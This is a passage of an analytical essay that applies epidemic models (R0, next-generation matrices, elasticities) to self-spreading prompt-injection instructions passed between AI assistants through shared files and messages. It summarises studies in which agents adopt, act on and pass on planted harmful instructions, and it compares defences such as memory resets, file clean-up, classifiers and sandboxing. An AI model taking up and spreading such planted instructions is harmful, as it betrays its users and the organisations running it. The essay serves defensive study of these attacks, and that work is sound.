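Only 18 to 55 per cent of clean assistants' reads were of an infected file, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that spread depends mainly on these encounters. But cutting adoption by the same percentage would reduce spread as much, so this does not make encounters the best target. The encounter rate also rises as infected files accumulate, so it can't be used directly in K, which requires the number of readers each infected file reaches while almost all assistants are still clean.

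The early reproduction numbers of 1.3 to 2.1 need similar care. Infected assistants typically took about 10 time steps to infect another, and by step 20 between 36 and 43 per cent of assistants were already infected with every model except Luna. If, on average, a third of potential targets were no longer available, a measured 1.6 would correspond to 2.4 in an uninfected network. Kimi's value comes from 25 assistants, one of which infected 19 others, and the average would be about 1.4 without that one. Because the researchers designed the larger networks to keep outbreaks from dying out, values above 1 are weak evidence about real offices.

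In these runs, the most prolific 20 per cent of infected assistants caused 69 per cent of transmissions, while 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others. Some of this concentration is due to chance. If all infected assistants were equally infectious and caused one infection each on average, the top 20 per cent would still cause about half of all transmissions. Luna's figure was 49 per cent, so its assistants may have been equally infectious. For the other models, the figure was between 65 and 80 per cent.

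A defender could identify some of these spreaders in advance, because the three largest were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Widely read assistants weren't much more likely to catch the instruction. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93 per cent of the well-connected ones eventually caught it, compared with 92 per cent of the others. These results suggest dividing assistants into host types by readership. If widely read assistants also infect the same mix of types as everyone else, their class elasticity equals their share of transmissions. At a share of 60 per cent, blocking half of their transmissions would lower R0 by 30 per cent.

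The main results also depend on assistants being able to contact an outside server, which kept the instruction intact as it spread. When the researchers tested a version without the server on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one planted file infected an average of 21 per cent of assistants. Infected assistants left the instruction out of 32 per cent of their files at the first step in the chain and about 65 per cent at the next two. Restricting outside connections therefore probably lowers onward reproduction a lot, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the model also changed.

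### Cleaning memories or cleaning files

In one of the larger DeepSeek runs, an assistant wrote a file at step 5 that directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. Counting the assistants those 14 went on to infect, the file accounts for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted file did not take up the instruction, but three later readers did. Those three and the assistants downstream of them account for 25 of that run's 28 infections.

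An analyst can represent this persistence by making files a host type. Assistants infect files by writing them, and files infect the assistants that read them. Suppose each infected assistant writes 2 infected files before clean-up, and each of those files infects 0.8 assistants before someone removes it. With assistants first:

```
K = | 0    0.8 |     R0 = √(2 × 0.8) = 1.26
    | 2    0   |
```

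As with people and mosquitoes, each entry has an elasticity of one half. Cleaning memories 10 per cent sooner therefore has the same effect on R0 as cleaning files 10 per cent sooner, so the choice between them depends on timing, cost and other routes of spread.

Resetting infected memories seems to give defenders more time than removing infected files. In the larger runs, the median time from an assistant writing an infected file to the file infecting a reader was 3 steps, while the median time from an assistant's own infection to the infections it caused was 10 steps. Removing each infected file 5 steps after its creation would therefore be too late to stop most of its infections, but resetting each infected memory after 5 steps would catch many assistants before they had written anything infectious.

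Direct messages also favour interventions on memories. If each infected assistant in the example also infected an average of 0.5 others by message, R0 would rise to 1.54. The class elasticity would be 0.60 for assistants and 0.40 for files, because messages let the instruction spread without a file.

In a single mass clean-up, cleaning files can prevent more infections than resetting assistants. Suppose there are 10 infected assistants and 30 infected files. If a defender resets every assistant's memory, the files will infect about 24 assistants. If the defender cleans every file instead, the 10 assistants will write 20 new infected files, which will infect about 16 assistants. Cleaning files works better here because there are three times as many infected files as infected assistants, although each file contributes only 0.63 times as much to later spread. Neither clean-up changes K, so the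 outbreak will grow back by 60 per cent with each cycle from assistant to file to assistant.

Waiting for agents to recover on their own is unlikely to help. *Share-Borne AI Virus* finds that infected assistants kept the instruction in memory almost every time, for up to 15 steps.

### What changes adoption

Adoption depends on how an instruction arrives as well as on the model that receives it. Wu and colleagues used 20 scenarios and four model versions to test whether agents would continue a harmful task that seemed to be already under way. The agents acted harmfully in 0 to 5 per cent of cases on normal tasks, 10 to 90 per cent when they received the harmful request directly, and 40 to 95 per cent when the researchers inserted the same task, unfinished, into the agents' history. Every model acted harmfully more often with the inserted history than with the direct request.

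A model that rarely starts harmful behaviour can therefore still readily continue it, so ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to adoption. But Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the affected agents would pass the behaviour on, and all the inserted histories came from one modified Qwen model. At best, the results estimate one factor in one column of K.

For one model, GLM-5.3 Flash, incomplete histories led to harm in 6 of the 22 cases that included a fully specified action and in none of the 38 that didn't. Removing pending actions when one agent hands work to another might therefore lower adoption, although nobody in the study tried it.

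Evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. One harmful idea spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. Their rule of thumb is that an idea spreads if each infected agent interacts with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per interaction. A warning that lowered p from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise this threshold from 2 to 20.

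Warnings worked less well in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested an attack that rewrites an agent's settings. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant software also used in the shared-file study. Across four models, the most specific warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. The estimate of adoption also depends on the number of attempts, because the attack could try each target up to three times. Against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, the attack succeeded on the first attempt for 22 per cent of targets and within three attempts for 40 per cent. Limiting repeated approaches from the same sender could therefore lower adoption without any change to the model.

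Checks outside the model may be more dependable. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests an off-the-shelf classifier that examines what assistants save to memory. The classifier flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions. Asking it whether an instruction came from someone other than the user reduced these false alarms to 4 of 24. The check protects the assistant but leaves the infected file in circulation.

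### Two formulas for the same attack

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on five models. They counted a trial as a success if the target saved the instruction, carried out its harmful action after a restart and passed the instruction on. Success rates ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. The researchers projected an outbreak by assuming a network of identical agents that each contact five others per cycle, but they did not measure this contact rate.

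Their first formula multiplies contacts by the success rate, which gives 2.0 to 4.2. They call this R0, but it is the number of new infections per infected agent per cycle, and it has no term for removal. Their second formula includes clean-up. If k is the number of contacts, s the success rate and γ the chance that an infected agent gets cleaned up in a given cycle, then

```
R0 = ln(1 + k·s) / −ln(1 − γ)
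```

The formula converts both per-cycle figures to continuous rates and divides one by the other, giving 21 to 32 when γ is 5 per cent and 1.6 to 2.4 when γ is 50 per cent.

Under the first formula, R0 has an elasticity of 1 to the success rate and 0 to clean-up, so clean-up looks worthless. Under the second, the elasticity is −1 to the continuous removal rate and only 0.49 to 0.61 to the success rate, so clean-up ranks first. (For the per-cycle chance γ, the elasticity is −1.03 at 5 per cent and −1.44 at 50 per cent.)

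The elasticity to success is lower because of the logarithm. Converting to a continuous rate assumes that newly infected agents start infecting others immediately, so some of the growth within each cycle comes from compounding. Doubling the infections per cycle therefore requires less than twice the continuous rate.

A third calculation removes that assumption. If infected agents infect k·s others in each whole cycle and stay infected for 1/γ cycles on average, R0 is k·s/γ. This gives an R0 of 40 to 84 at 5 per cent clean-up and 4.0 to 8.4 at 50 per cent. The elasticity is 1 for success and −1 for clean-up, so the two rank equally.

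| Calculation | R0 at 5% clean-up | R0 at 50% clean-up | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts × success | 2.0–4.2 | 2.0–4.2 | Lower success |
| Continuous rates | 21–32 | 1.6–2.4 | Faster clean-up |
| Whole cycles | 40–84 | 4.0–8.4 | Tie |

The first formula is unsuitable for comparing clean-up with other defences. Choosing between the other two requires knowing how soon a newly infected agent starts infecting others, which can't be inferred from the success rates.

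Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean-up alone can't prevent a large outbreak, but the highest rate they tried was 50 per cent per cycle. Their second formula gives an R0 below 1 when clean-up exceeds 67 per cent per cycle for Kimi or 81 per cent for Minimax. Whether a defender could achieve those rates depends on how long a cycle lasts.

Another problem is that an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action runs. Preventing agents from running unapproved commands therefore reduced the success rate to zero, and all three calculations would put R0 at zero. But 75 per cent of targets still saved the instruction and 70 per cent still passed it on, which at five contacts means 3.5 new infections per cycle. A calculation of R0 should count only the steps needed for spread. On that basis, blocking commands prevents harm but barely affects R0.

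Confining the agents' tools to a temporary environment stopped the spread because changes to the settings disappeared at the end of each session. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read enabled this protection.

### The missing entries between models

Every assistant in a given *Share-Borne AI Virus* run used the same model, and Zhang and colleagues assumed identical agents in their projection. Neither study measured how readily an instruction passes from one model to a different one. Organisations that use several models need those measurements to rank defences.

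Suppose half the assistants in a fleet run DeepSeek and half run Luna, and each assistant exchanges files equally with both halves. If the early reproduction numbers are accurate, each model's within-model entry is half its single-model value, or 0.795 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Luna. The cross-model entries are unknown, so the table compares two invented values, each used in both directions.

| | Cross-model entries of 0.1 | Cross-model entries of 0.7 |
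|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| Elasticity, DeepSeek to DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Elasticity, Luna to Luna | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Elasticity, between models (both directions) | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The single-model data are the same in both cases, but the outbreak dies out in the first and grows in the second. Filtering files works best among the DeepSeek assistants in the first case, while filtering files that pass between the models is more effective in the second.

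The higher value is roughly what would follow if adoption depended only on the reader's model and onward reproduction only on the writer's. The cross-model entries would then average about 0.72. The actual average may be lower. The researchers developed the instruction separately for each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS and 4,002 for Luna, so wording that works on one model may fail on another. Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect ideas to survive less easily in a varied population.

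A literature search found no experiment that measured infections in both directions between different models, though one may exist. The closest work, *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), reports a three-by-three matrix for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude with a dominant eigenvalue of 1.296. Its entries measure how far one model's reasoning preferences shift after another model has judged its answers, rather than infection. Liu also sets every diagonal entry to 1, so the eigenvalue can't be lower than 1 regardless of the data.

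Random noise could explain most of the eigenvalue's excess over 1. In a version of the experiment with only DeepSeek agents, Liu replaced the judges with coin flips and still found an average shift of 0.134. A matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.134 everywhere else has an eigenvalue of 1.268. The experiment's matrix therefore can't be used in place of K.

### An experiment to fill the matrix

Researchers could measure the missing entries in an isolated network with a harmless instruction, such as a request to mention a particular colour. All the assistants would use the same software and do the same kinds of work. The researchers would assign models to roles at random, so that no model's output would be read more widely than the others'.

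To measure one column of K, investigators would let a single infected assistant of that type work for a fixed period. Whenever it infected a clean assistant, they would record that assistant's model, the file and the time, then restore the assistant to a saved clean state. Counting each newly infected assistant once would give the number of infections caused in a clean population. The Powassan virus matrix used this method, which avoids the shortage of clean targets that distorts counts from finished outbreaks.

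The starting assistant should catch the instruction from another assistant, because a copy that has passed through a model may spread less well than the original. If the researchers don't clean up the starting assistant during the run, they can use the recorded times to calculate K for any clean-up schedule. Recording the author and readers of every file would also provide the entries needed to treat files as hosts.

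Because a few assistants cause many infections, each model would need a fairly large number of runs. With an average of 1.6 infections and the variation seen in the shared-file study, about 120 starting infections per model would give each column total a standard error of 0.2. A separate test could estimate adoption for every pair of models by giving infected files from one model to clean assistants running the other. Four models make 16 ordered pairs, including same-model pairs, and about 100 reads per pair would estimate adoption to within 10 percentage points. The researchers should repeat both tests with instructions developed on different models, since the cross-model entries may depend on which model the attacker was targeting.

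Wu and colleagues call for population experiments that vary the network, the starting point and the defences while recording what each agent reads. Such an experiment could test the ranking of interventions. In the DeepSeek and Luna example with cross-model entries of 0.7, halving transmission between the models should lower R0 from 1.43 to 1.08, while halving transmission among DeepSeek assistants should lower it to 1.24. With cross-model entries of 0.1, the first intervention should lower R0 from 0.85 to 0.81, and the second should lower it to 0.69. After measuring K, researchers could apply each intervention to new mixed groups and check whether the one with the larger predicted effect slows early spread more.

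## How parameter uncertainty changes the ranking

Even the experiment outlined above would measure K with some error, and most published matrices rest on weaker data. These errors affect R0 and the ranking of interventions to different extents.

Two changes to Matsuoka's agent example show that the size of R0 doesn't determine the ranking. Doubling all four entries doubles R0 but leaves the ranking unchanged, as with a more contagious variant of a disease. Dividing the N-to-N entry by 1.5 and multiplying the S-to-S entry by 1.5 lowers R0 only slightly, from 1.092 to 1.065, but N's class elasticity falls from 0.65 to 0.41, and S becomes the better target.

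### How errors in the entries combine

If the errors in K are small, the error in R0 is approximately the sum of each entry's error times its sensitivity. Squaring that sum and averaging over the possible errors gives the variance of R0:

```
Var(R0) ≈ Σ s_a s_b Cov(a, b)
```

The sum covers every pair of entries a and b, including each entry paired with itself. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, and an entry's covariance with itself is its variance. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. For percentage errors, the same formula applies to logarithms, with elasticities in place of sensitivities:

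```
Var(ln R0) ≈ Σ e_a e_b Cov(ln a, ln b)
```

Suppose the 90 per cent interval for each entry in the agent example runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, so the logarithm of each entry follows a bell curve. Each logarithm then has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.421. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and ln R0 has a standard deviation of 0.233. The table compares this with two cases in which the errors are correlated. The next subsection explains the last column.

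| Correlation between errors | 90% interval for R0 | Chance that S should rank above N |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 to 1.60 | 20% |
| 0.8 between every pair | 0.57 to 2.08 | 3% |
| Perfect | 0.55 to 2.18 | 0% |

Errors in the entries are positively correlated when the entries share an unknown factor, such as the number of messages that all agents send per day. This makes R0 less certain but the ranking more certain. Negative correlation can have the opposite effect. If a defender knows how fast an outbreak is growing but not which class is responsible, a higher N-to-N entry implies a lower S-to-S entry. With a correlation of −0.5 between them, the chance of a reversal rises from 20 to 24 per cent.

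The delta method treats ln R0 as a linear function of the logarithms of the entries. The true function is convex, so the intervals in the first two rows are somewhat too low. With independent errors, the method understates R0 by roughly 8 per cent on average.

### When the order reverses

Analysts calculate elasticities from the same uncertain entries as R0, so the elasticities have errors too. With two host types, the condition for a reversal is simple. R0 satisfies

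```
(R0 − k_NN) × (R0 − k_SS) = k_NS × k_SN
```

N's class elasticity is v_N w_N / (v·w), which is also the sensitivity of R0 to k_NN. Differentiating the equation with respect to k_NN therefore gives

```
N's class elasticity = (R0 − k_SS) / (2R0 − k_NN − k_SS)
```

S's class elasticity has the same denominator, but its numerator is R0 − k_NN. N therefore ranks above S exactly when k_NN is greater than k_SS. The two cross-infection entries affect the size of N's lead but can't reverse the order. Halving both raises N's class elasticity from 0.65 to 0.77, and doubling both lowers it to 0.58.

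The rule also holds for large cuts, as long as they are the same size for both classes. Halving what N agents pass on gives a matrix with the same determinant as halving what S agents pass on, so the matrix with the smaller trace has the lower R0. If k_NN is greater than k_SS, halving what N agents pass on gives the smaller trace.

The order in the agent example is therefore wrong only if the true S-to-S entry exceeds the true N-to-N entry. The estimates are 0.45 and 0.75, and their logarithms differ by 0.511. With independent errors, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.421 × √2 = 0.596, so it is 0.86 standard deviations from zero, which gives the 20 per cent chance of a reversal in the table. If each 90 per cent interval spans a factor of three either way, instead of two, the chance rises to 29 per cent.

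Intervals this wide are not unusual. *Sensitivity analysis of a branching process evolving on a network* cites estimates between 0.55 and 1.44 for the number of infectious contacts a person with seasonal influenza makes per day. Estimates for AI agents are likely to be less certain, since influenza is one of the best-studied infections.

With three or more host types, comparing diagonal entries is no longer enough, because one of the two types being compared can matter mainly through its effect on a third. An analyst then has to simulate the errors in the parameter estimates.

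### Sampling many possible matrices

Elasticities describe small changes around one set of estimates. Global sensitivity analysis instead varies all the uncertain inputs at once, over the whole range of values they might have. Vizi, Korir and colleagues (2025), in *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis in Age Stratified Epidemic Models*, use Latin hypercube sampling, which covers these ranges with relatively few model runs. To draw 1,000 combinations of inputs:

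1. Choose a range and a probability distribution for each input.
2. Divide each range into 1,000 intervals of equal probability and draw one value from each interval.
3. Shuffle each input's 1,000 values separately, then take the first value of every input as the first combination, the second values as the second combination, and so on.
4. Calculate R0, or whatever other result is of interest, for each combination.

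Latin hypercube sampling covers every part of each input's range, which purely random draws might not do. The number of sampled combinations of input values should be more than 4/3 times the number of inputs, so a model with 136 contact rates needs at least 182.

The partial rank correlation coefficient measures how closely the result follows one input after allowing for the others. The analyst replaces every value with its rank among the 1,000 and fits two linear regressions. One predicts the result's ranks from the ranks of the other inputs, and the second predicts the chosen input's ranks from the same set. The coefficient is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. A value near 1 or −1 indicates a strong influence, and a value near zero indicates a weak one. Because the method uses ranks, it can handle curved relationships, but only if the result always rises or always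 falls as the input increases. R0 meets this condition for every entry of K because raising an entry never lowers R0.

Variance-based methods, such as Sobol's, divide the variance of the result among the inputs. To find an input's share, the analyst holds that input at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for each value the input could take. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is the input's first-order index. Any variance that the first-order indices leave unexplained comes from interactions between inputs.

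Suppose a defender of the agent fleet is unsure about message volume and about whether S agents share an unrecorded folder. Message volume multiplies every entry of K by 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. At average volume, k_SS is 0.45 if the agents don't share a folder (60 per cent probability) and 1.25 if they do (40 per cent). Message volume then accounts for 87 per cent of the variance of R0, the folder for 10 per cent, and the interaction between them for 3 per cent.

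These indices could easily mislead someone choosing a target. Message volume causes most of the uncertainty in R0, but it doesn't affect whether N or S should come first. That depends only on whether the folder exists, because k_SS exceeds k_NN only if it does. A high index for message volume also doesn't show that limiting messages would be a good intervention. The index depends on the range assumed for message volume, so better records would narrow that range and lower the index even if the agents' behavior didn't change.

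The analyst can solve part of this problem by applying the same method to the difference between R0 after halving N's onward transmission and R0 after halving S's. The folder then accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in that difference, the interaction for 20 per cent, and message volume alone for less than 1 per cent.

### Age groups and assumed susceptibility

Korir and Vizi compared their eigenvector-based sensitivities with the earlier sampling results for COVID-19 in Hungary, which came from 10,000 simulations. Both methods gave high values to contacts between people aged 35 to 39 and those aged 30 to 34 or 40 to 44. When Korir and Vizi added up their sensitivities by age group, people aged 30 to 44 ranked highest.

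This is encouraging for the eigenvector method, which needs only one matrix, because it shows that the method can reproduce the results of an analysis that needs more computation. But the comparison relies on heat maps, without a numerical measure of agreement. Both analyses also use the same contact estimates and assumption about susceptibility, so an error in these inputs would affect both.

The sampling ranges also differ from measurement errors. Vizi and colleagues kept contacts at home fixed and reduced all other contacts by random proportions, from zero up to the uniform cut that would bring R0 down to 1. They used the same range for every pair of age groups, although they note that some age groups are harder to survey than others. The results therefore show which contacts matter most when all vary over the same percentage range. Vizi and colleagues want to use the method to direct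 data collection, which would require wider ranges for the contacts that surveys measure poorly.

The p-values in the sampling study depend on the number of simulations, and with enough runs even a tiny influence becomes statistically significant. A low p-value therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the contact data.

Korir and Vizi acknowledge that their method gives no measure of confidence in the results for each age group. They report that the pattern in Hungary stays the same for different assumed values of R0, and they treat this as evidence of robustness. However, changing R0 in their model multiplies every entry of K by the same number, so it could not have changed the ranking.

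Assumptions about susceptibility can change the ranking. The Hungarian analysis assumes that people under 20 are half as susceptible as adults. The United Kingdom analysis assumes equal susceptibility at all ages, and people aged 10 to 19 are the leading contributors. The British Columbia model halves the susceptibility of people aged 17 and under, and those aged 6 to 17 contribute least despite having many contacts.

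The three analyses use different contact data and epidemic models, so susceptibility may not explain all of these differences. Korir and Vizi did not model any country under both assumptions. A hypothetical population with equal numbers of adults and children can isolate the effect of susceptibility. If everyone is equally susceptible, each infected child infects 1.2 children and 0.3 adults, and each infected adult infects 0.9 adults and 0.3 children. Halving children's susceptibility halves the number of children each infected person infects.

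| Children's susceptibility relative to adults | R0 | Children's class elasticity | Adults' class elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The ranking of children and adults reverses at the point where children are 75 per cent as susceptible as adults, because child-to-child spread then equals adult-to-adult spread. If the evidence on susceptibility allows any value from 50 to 100 per cent, even perfect contact data can't determine which group should come first.

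### How rankings performed in conservation biology

Ecologists began testing elasticity rankings in the 1990s, for population growth rather than R0. *Interpretation of elasticity matrices* compared 16 populations of a common thistle and 15 of a rare lousewort, and concluded that reading elasticities naively could lead to the wrong management decisions.

In *Reliability of Conservation Actions Based on Elasticity Analysis of Matrix Models*, Mills, Doak and Wisdom (1999) tested elasticity analysis on prairie chickens, desert tortoises and killer whales. When they changed one rate at a time across its observed range, the top-ranked rate stayed first in all three species. For killer whales, however, if one maturation rate could go just 0.03 above its observed range, the survival rate ranked second would overtake the top-ranked rate, even though the latter's elasticity was originally 40 per cent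 higher.

Elasticities predicted the effects of equal 20 per cent changes well for prairie chickens and fairly well for tortoises. The predictions were much worse when the researchers changed pairs of rates to the highest or lowest values seen in nature. For tortoises, adding the two elasticities predicted the wrong direction of population change in 15 per cent of cases.

That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the problem came from ranking by elasticity alone, without considering how much each rate can change. The prediction simply added the elasticities together, so it could be wrong when a large fall in one rate outweighed a small rise in another with a higher elasticity. Growth rates of young tortoises, for example, could differ from their averages by more than 100 per cent. Multiplying each elasticity by the size of the change improved the predictions, although some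 for tortoises still had the wrong sign.

Wisdom, Mills and Doak (2000), in *Life Stage Simulation Analysis*, tested the effect of uncertainty more directly. For each of two species, they drew 1,000 matrices with randomly varied survival, growth and reproduction rates, and counted how often the rate ranked first in the average matrix did not rank first in the drawn ones.

| Species | Top-ranked rate | Lost first place, full variation | Lost first place, standard deviations halved |
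|---|---|---|---|
| Desert tortoise | Survival of early adults | 59% | 37% |
| Greater prairie chicken | Survival before adulthood | 1% | 0% |

The tortoise ranking was fragile, although early-adult survival appeared to lead by a wide margin. In the average matrix, its elasticity was 0.33, while late-adult survival ranked only seventh, at 0.06. But the annual survival rates were nearly equal, at 0.867 for early adults (standard deviation 0.129) and 0.860 for late adults (standard deviation 0.123), and fairly small changes in them caused large shifts in the elasticities. One of these two rates ranked first in more than 70 per cent of the matrices, usually whichever was higher in that matrix. This resembles the comparison of k_NN with k_SS in the agent example. The data therefore support protecting adult tortoises in general more strongly than protecting early adults in particular.

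The variation in this test combined errors in the estimates with real differences between places and years. More data would reduce the errors but not the real differences. If survival varies between sites, the best target may vary too, in which case no single ranking would be right for all of them. The same applies to fleets of agents in different organisations.

A stable ranking doesn't settle the choice of measure either. In *Sensitivity analysis to guide population recovery*, Wisdom and Mills had singled out one life stage as the most important for prairie chickens. The later study simulated conservation plans and found this too simple. Without any improvement, the population shrank by 8 per cent a year on average. Raising the survival of both eggs and broods by 10 per cent turned this into growth of 3 per cent. Raising adult survival by 10 per cent left the population shrinking by 5 per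 cent a year, but raising it by 20 per cent stopped the average decline. The population grew in 47 per cent of simulations with better egg and brood survival and in 44 per cent with the larger increase in adult survival, so the choice between those plans would depend mostly on cost and feasibility.

Correlations between rates also mattered. If better egg survival tended to go with worse brood survival, perhaps because of crowding, the same plan only kept the population stable on average, although the outcome varied less. Researchers rarely have the data to include these correlations. Of 121 demographic studies that Wisdom and colleagues checked, 74 reported how much the rates varied, but only four also reported how they varied together.

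Ehrlén and colleagues objected to the 1999 tests, and Mills, Doak and Wisdom replied in *Elasticity Analysis for Conservation Decision Making* (2001). The critics called the choice of the three species arbitrary and asked for evidence on how elasticities perform overall. They argued that conservationists should compare the changes in growth that real measures could achieve, instead of ranking elasticities. They also denied that unequal variation in the rates was a fault of elasticities, which describe only small changes around one set of values.

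Mills and colleagues answered that they had chosen the species because the data were complete, and that the cases the critics cited from De Kroon's review were no less arbitrary. They agreed that the mathematics was sound but objected to how it was applied, because most published studies had only average rates and ranked those by elasticity.

Both sides agreed that elasticities should be used with caution, but they disagreed mainly about how often elasticities mislead in practice, and three species are too few to settle that. Mills and colleagues noted in 1999 that the only detailed theoretical study, by Benton and Grant, had found relatively few changes in ranking. The critics' advice to compare achievable changes is sound, but the comparison still has to include the uncertainty in K.

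### Choosing a measure despite uncertainty

A simulation can report the probability that each measure ranks first and each measure's expected regret, both of which are more useful to a defender than a single ranking. A measure's regret in one simulated case is the R0 it gives minus the R0 the best available measure would have given. Expected regret is the average over all cases.

The example with the possible shared folder shows why both are needed. The table gives R0 at average message volume for two measures, assuming they cost the same.

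| Measure | No folder (60%) | Folder (40%) | Average R0 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve what N agents pass on | 0.746 | 1.362 | 0.992 | 0.135 |
| Halve what S agents pass on | 0.910 | 1.025 | 0.956 | 0.099 |

Acting on N is 60 per cent likely to be the better choice, but acting on S has lower expected regret because choosing S wrongly raises R0 by 0.164 compared with the better choice, while choosing N wrongly raises it by 0.337. Acting on N has the lower expected regret only if the probability of a shared folder is below about 33 per cent.

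Expected regret also shows how much a measurement is worth. If the defender could find out whether the folder exists before choosing, expected regret would fall from 0.099 to zero. A quick check that was right 90 per cent of the time would lower it to 0.023, about three quarters of the possible reduction. Measuring message volume would not reduce it, because the better intervention is the same at either volume.

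Message volume affects whether one measure is enough. Either measure alone brings R0 to 0.68 or less at the lower volume, whether or not the folder exists, but neither brings it below 1.12 at the higher volume. A defender who could afford both should therefore find out the message volume before deciding whether to buy the second.

The original example, with independent errors of a factor of two in all four entries, gives a similar result. The N-to-N entry accounts for about 66 per cent of the variance of ln R0 and the S-to-S entry for only 7 per cent, so an analyst who wanted a better estimate of R0 would measure N-to-N spread first. But the two measurements are equally useful for choosing between N and S, because measuring either entry perfectly lowers the chance of choosing the wrong class from 20 to about 16 per cent. Measuring both perfectly removes that risk, and measuring the cross-infection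 entries has no effect on it.

Research priorities should therefore depend on the decision. The study of influenza in US cities found that early growth was much more sensitive to transmission rates within cities than to travel between them. It concluded that imprecise epidemiological data limited such models more than imprecise travel data did. That conclusion is useful for forecasting, but an agency choosing which city to vaccinate first needs to know which uncertain rates could change the cities' ranking.

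For a real system with many host types, an analyst can draw several thousand possible matrices, along with possible effects and costs for each intervention, and recompute R0 for every intervention in every draw. This also avoids the errors that come from using elasticities for large changes. To estimate the value of measuring a quantity, the analyst groups the draws by that quantity, picks the best intervention in each group, and calculates how much lower the average R0 is than with one intervention throughout. The draws should preserve known correlations, since treating a shared factor as several independent ones would exaggerate the chance that the ranking reverses. They also need updating as an outbreak changes K.

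Varying a model's parameters doesn't account for mistakes in the model itself unless the analyst also includes alternative models. Zhang and colleagues' two formulas for the same agent attack rank clean-up differently, and varying the inputs of only one would not reveal the disagreement. Hassall and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by running their tick model both with and without infection through eggs. A defender can give each version a probability, as with the shared folder, and calculate regret across all of them. If one measure gives the lowest R0 in every version, the defender can adopt it without working out which version is right.
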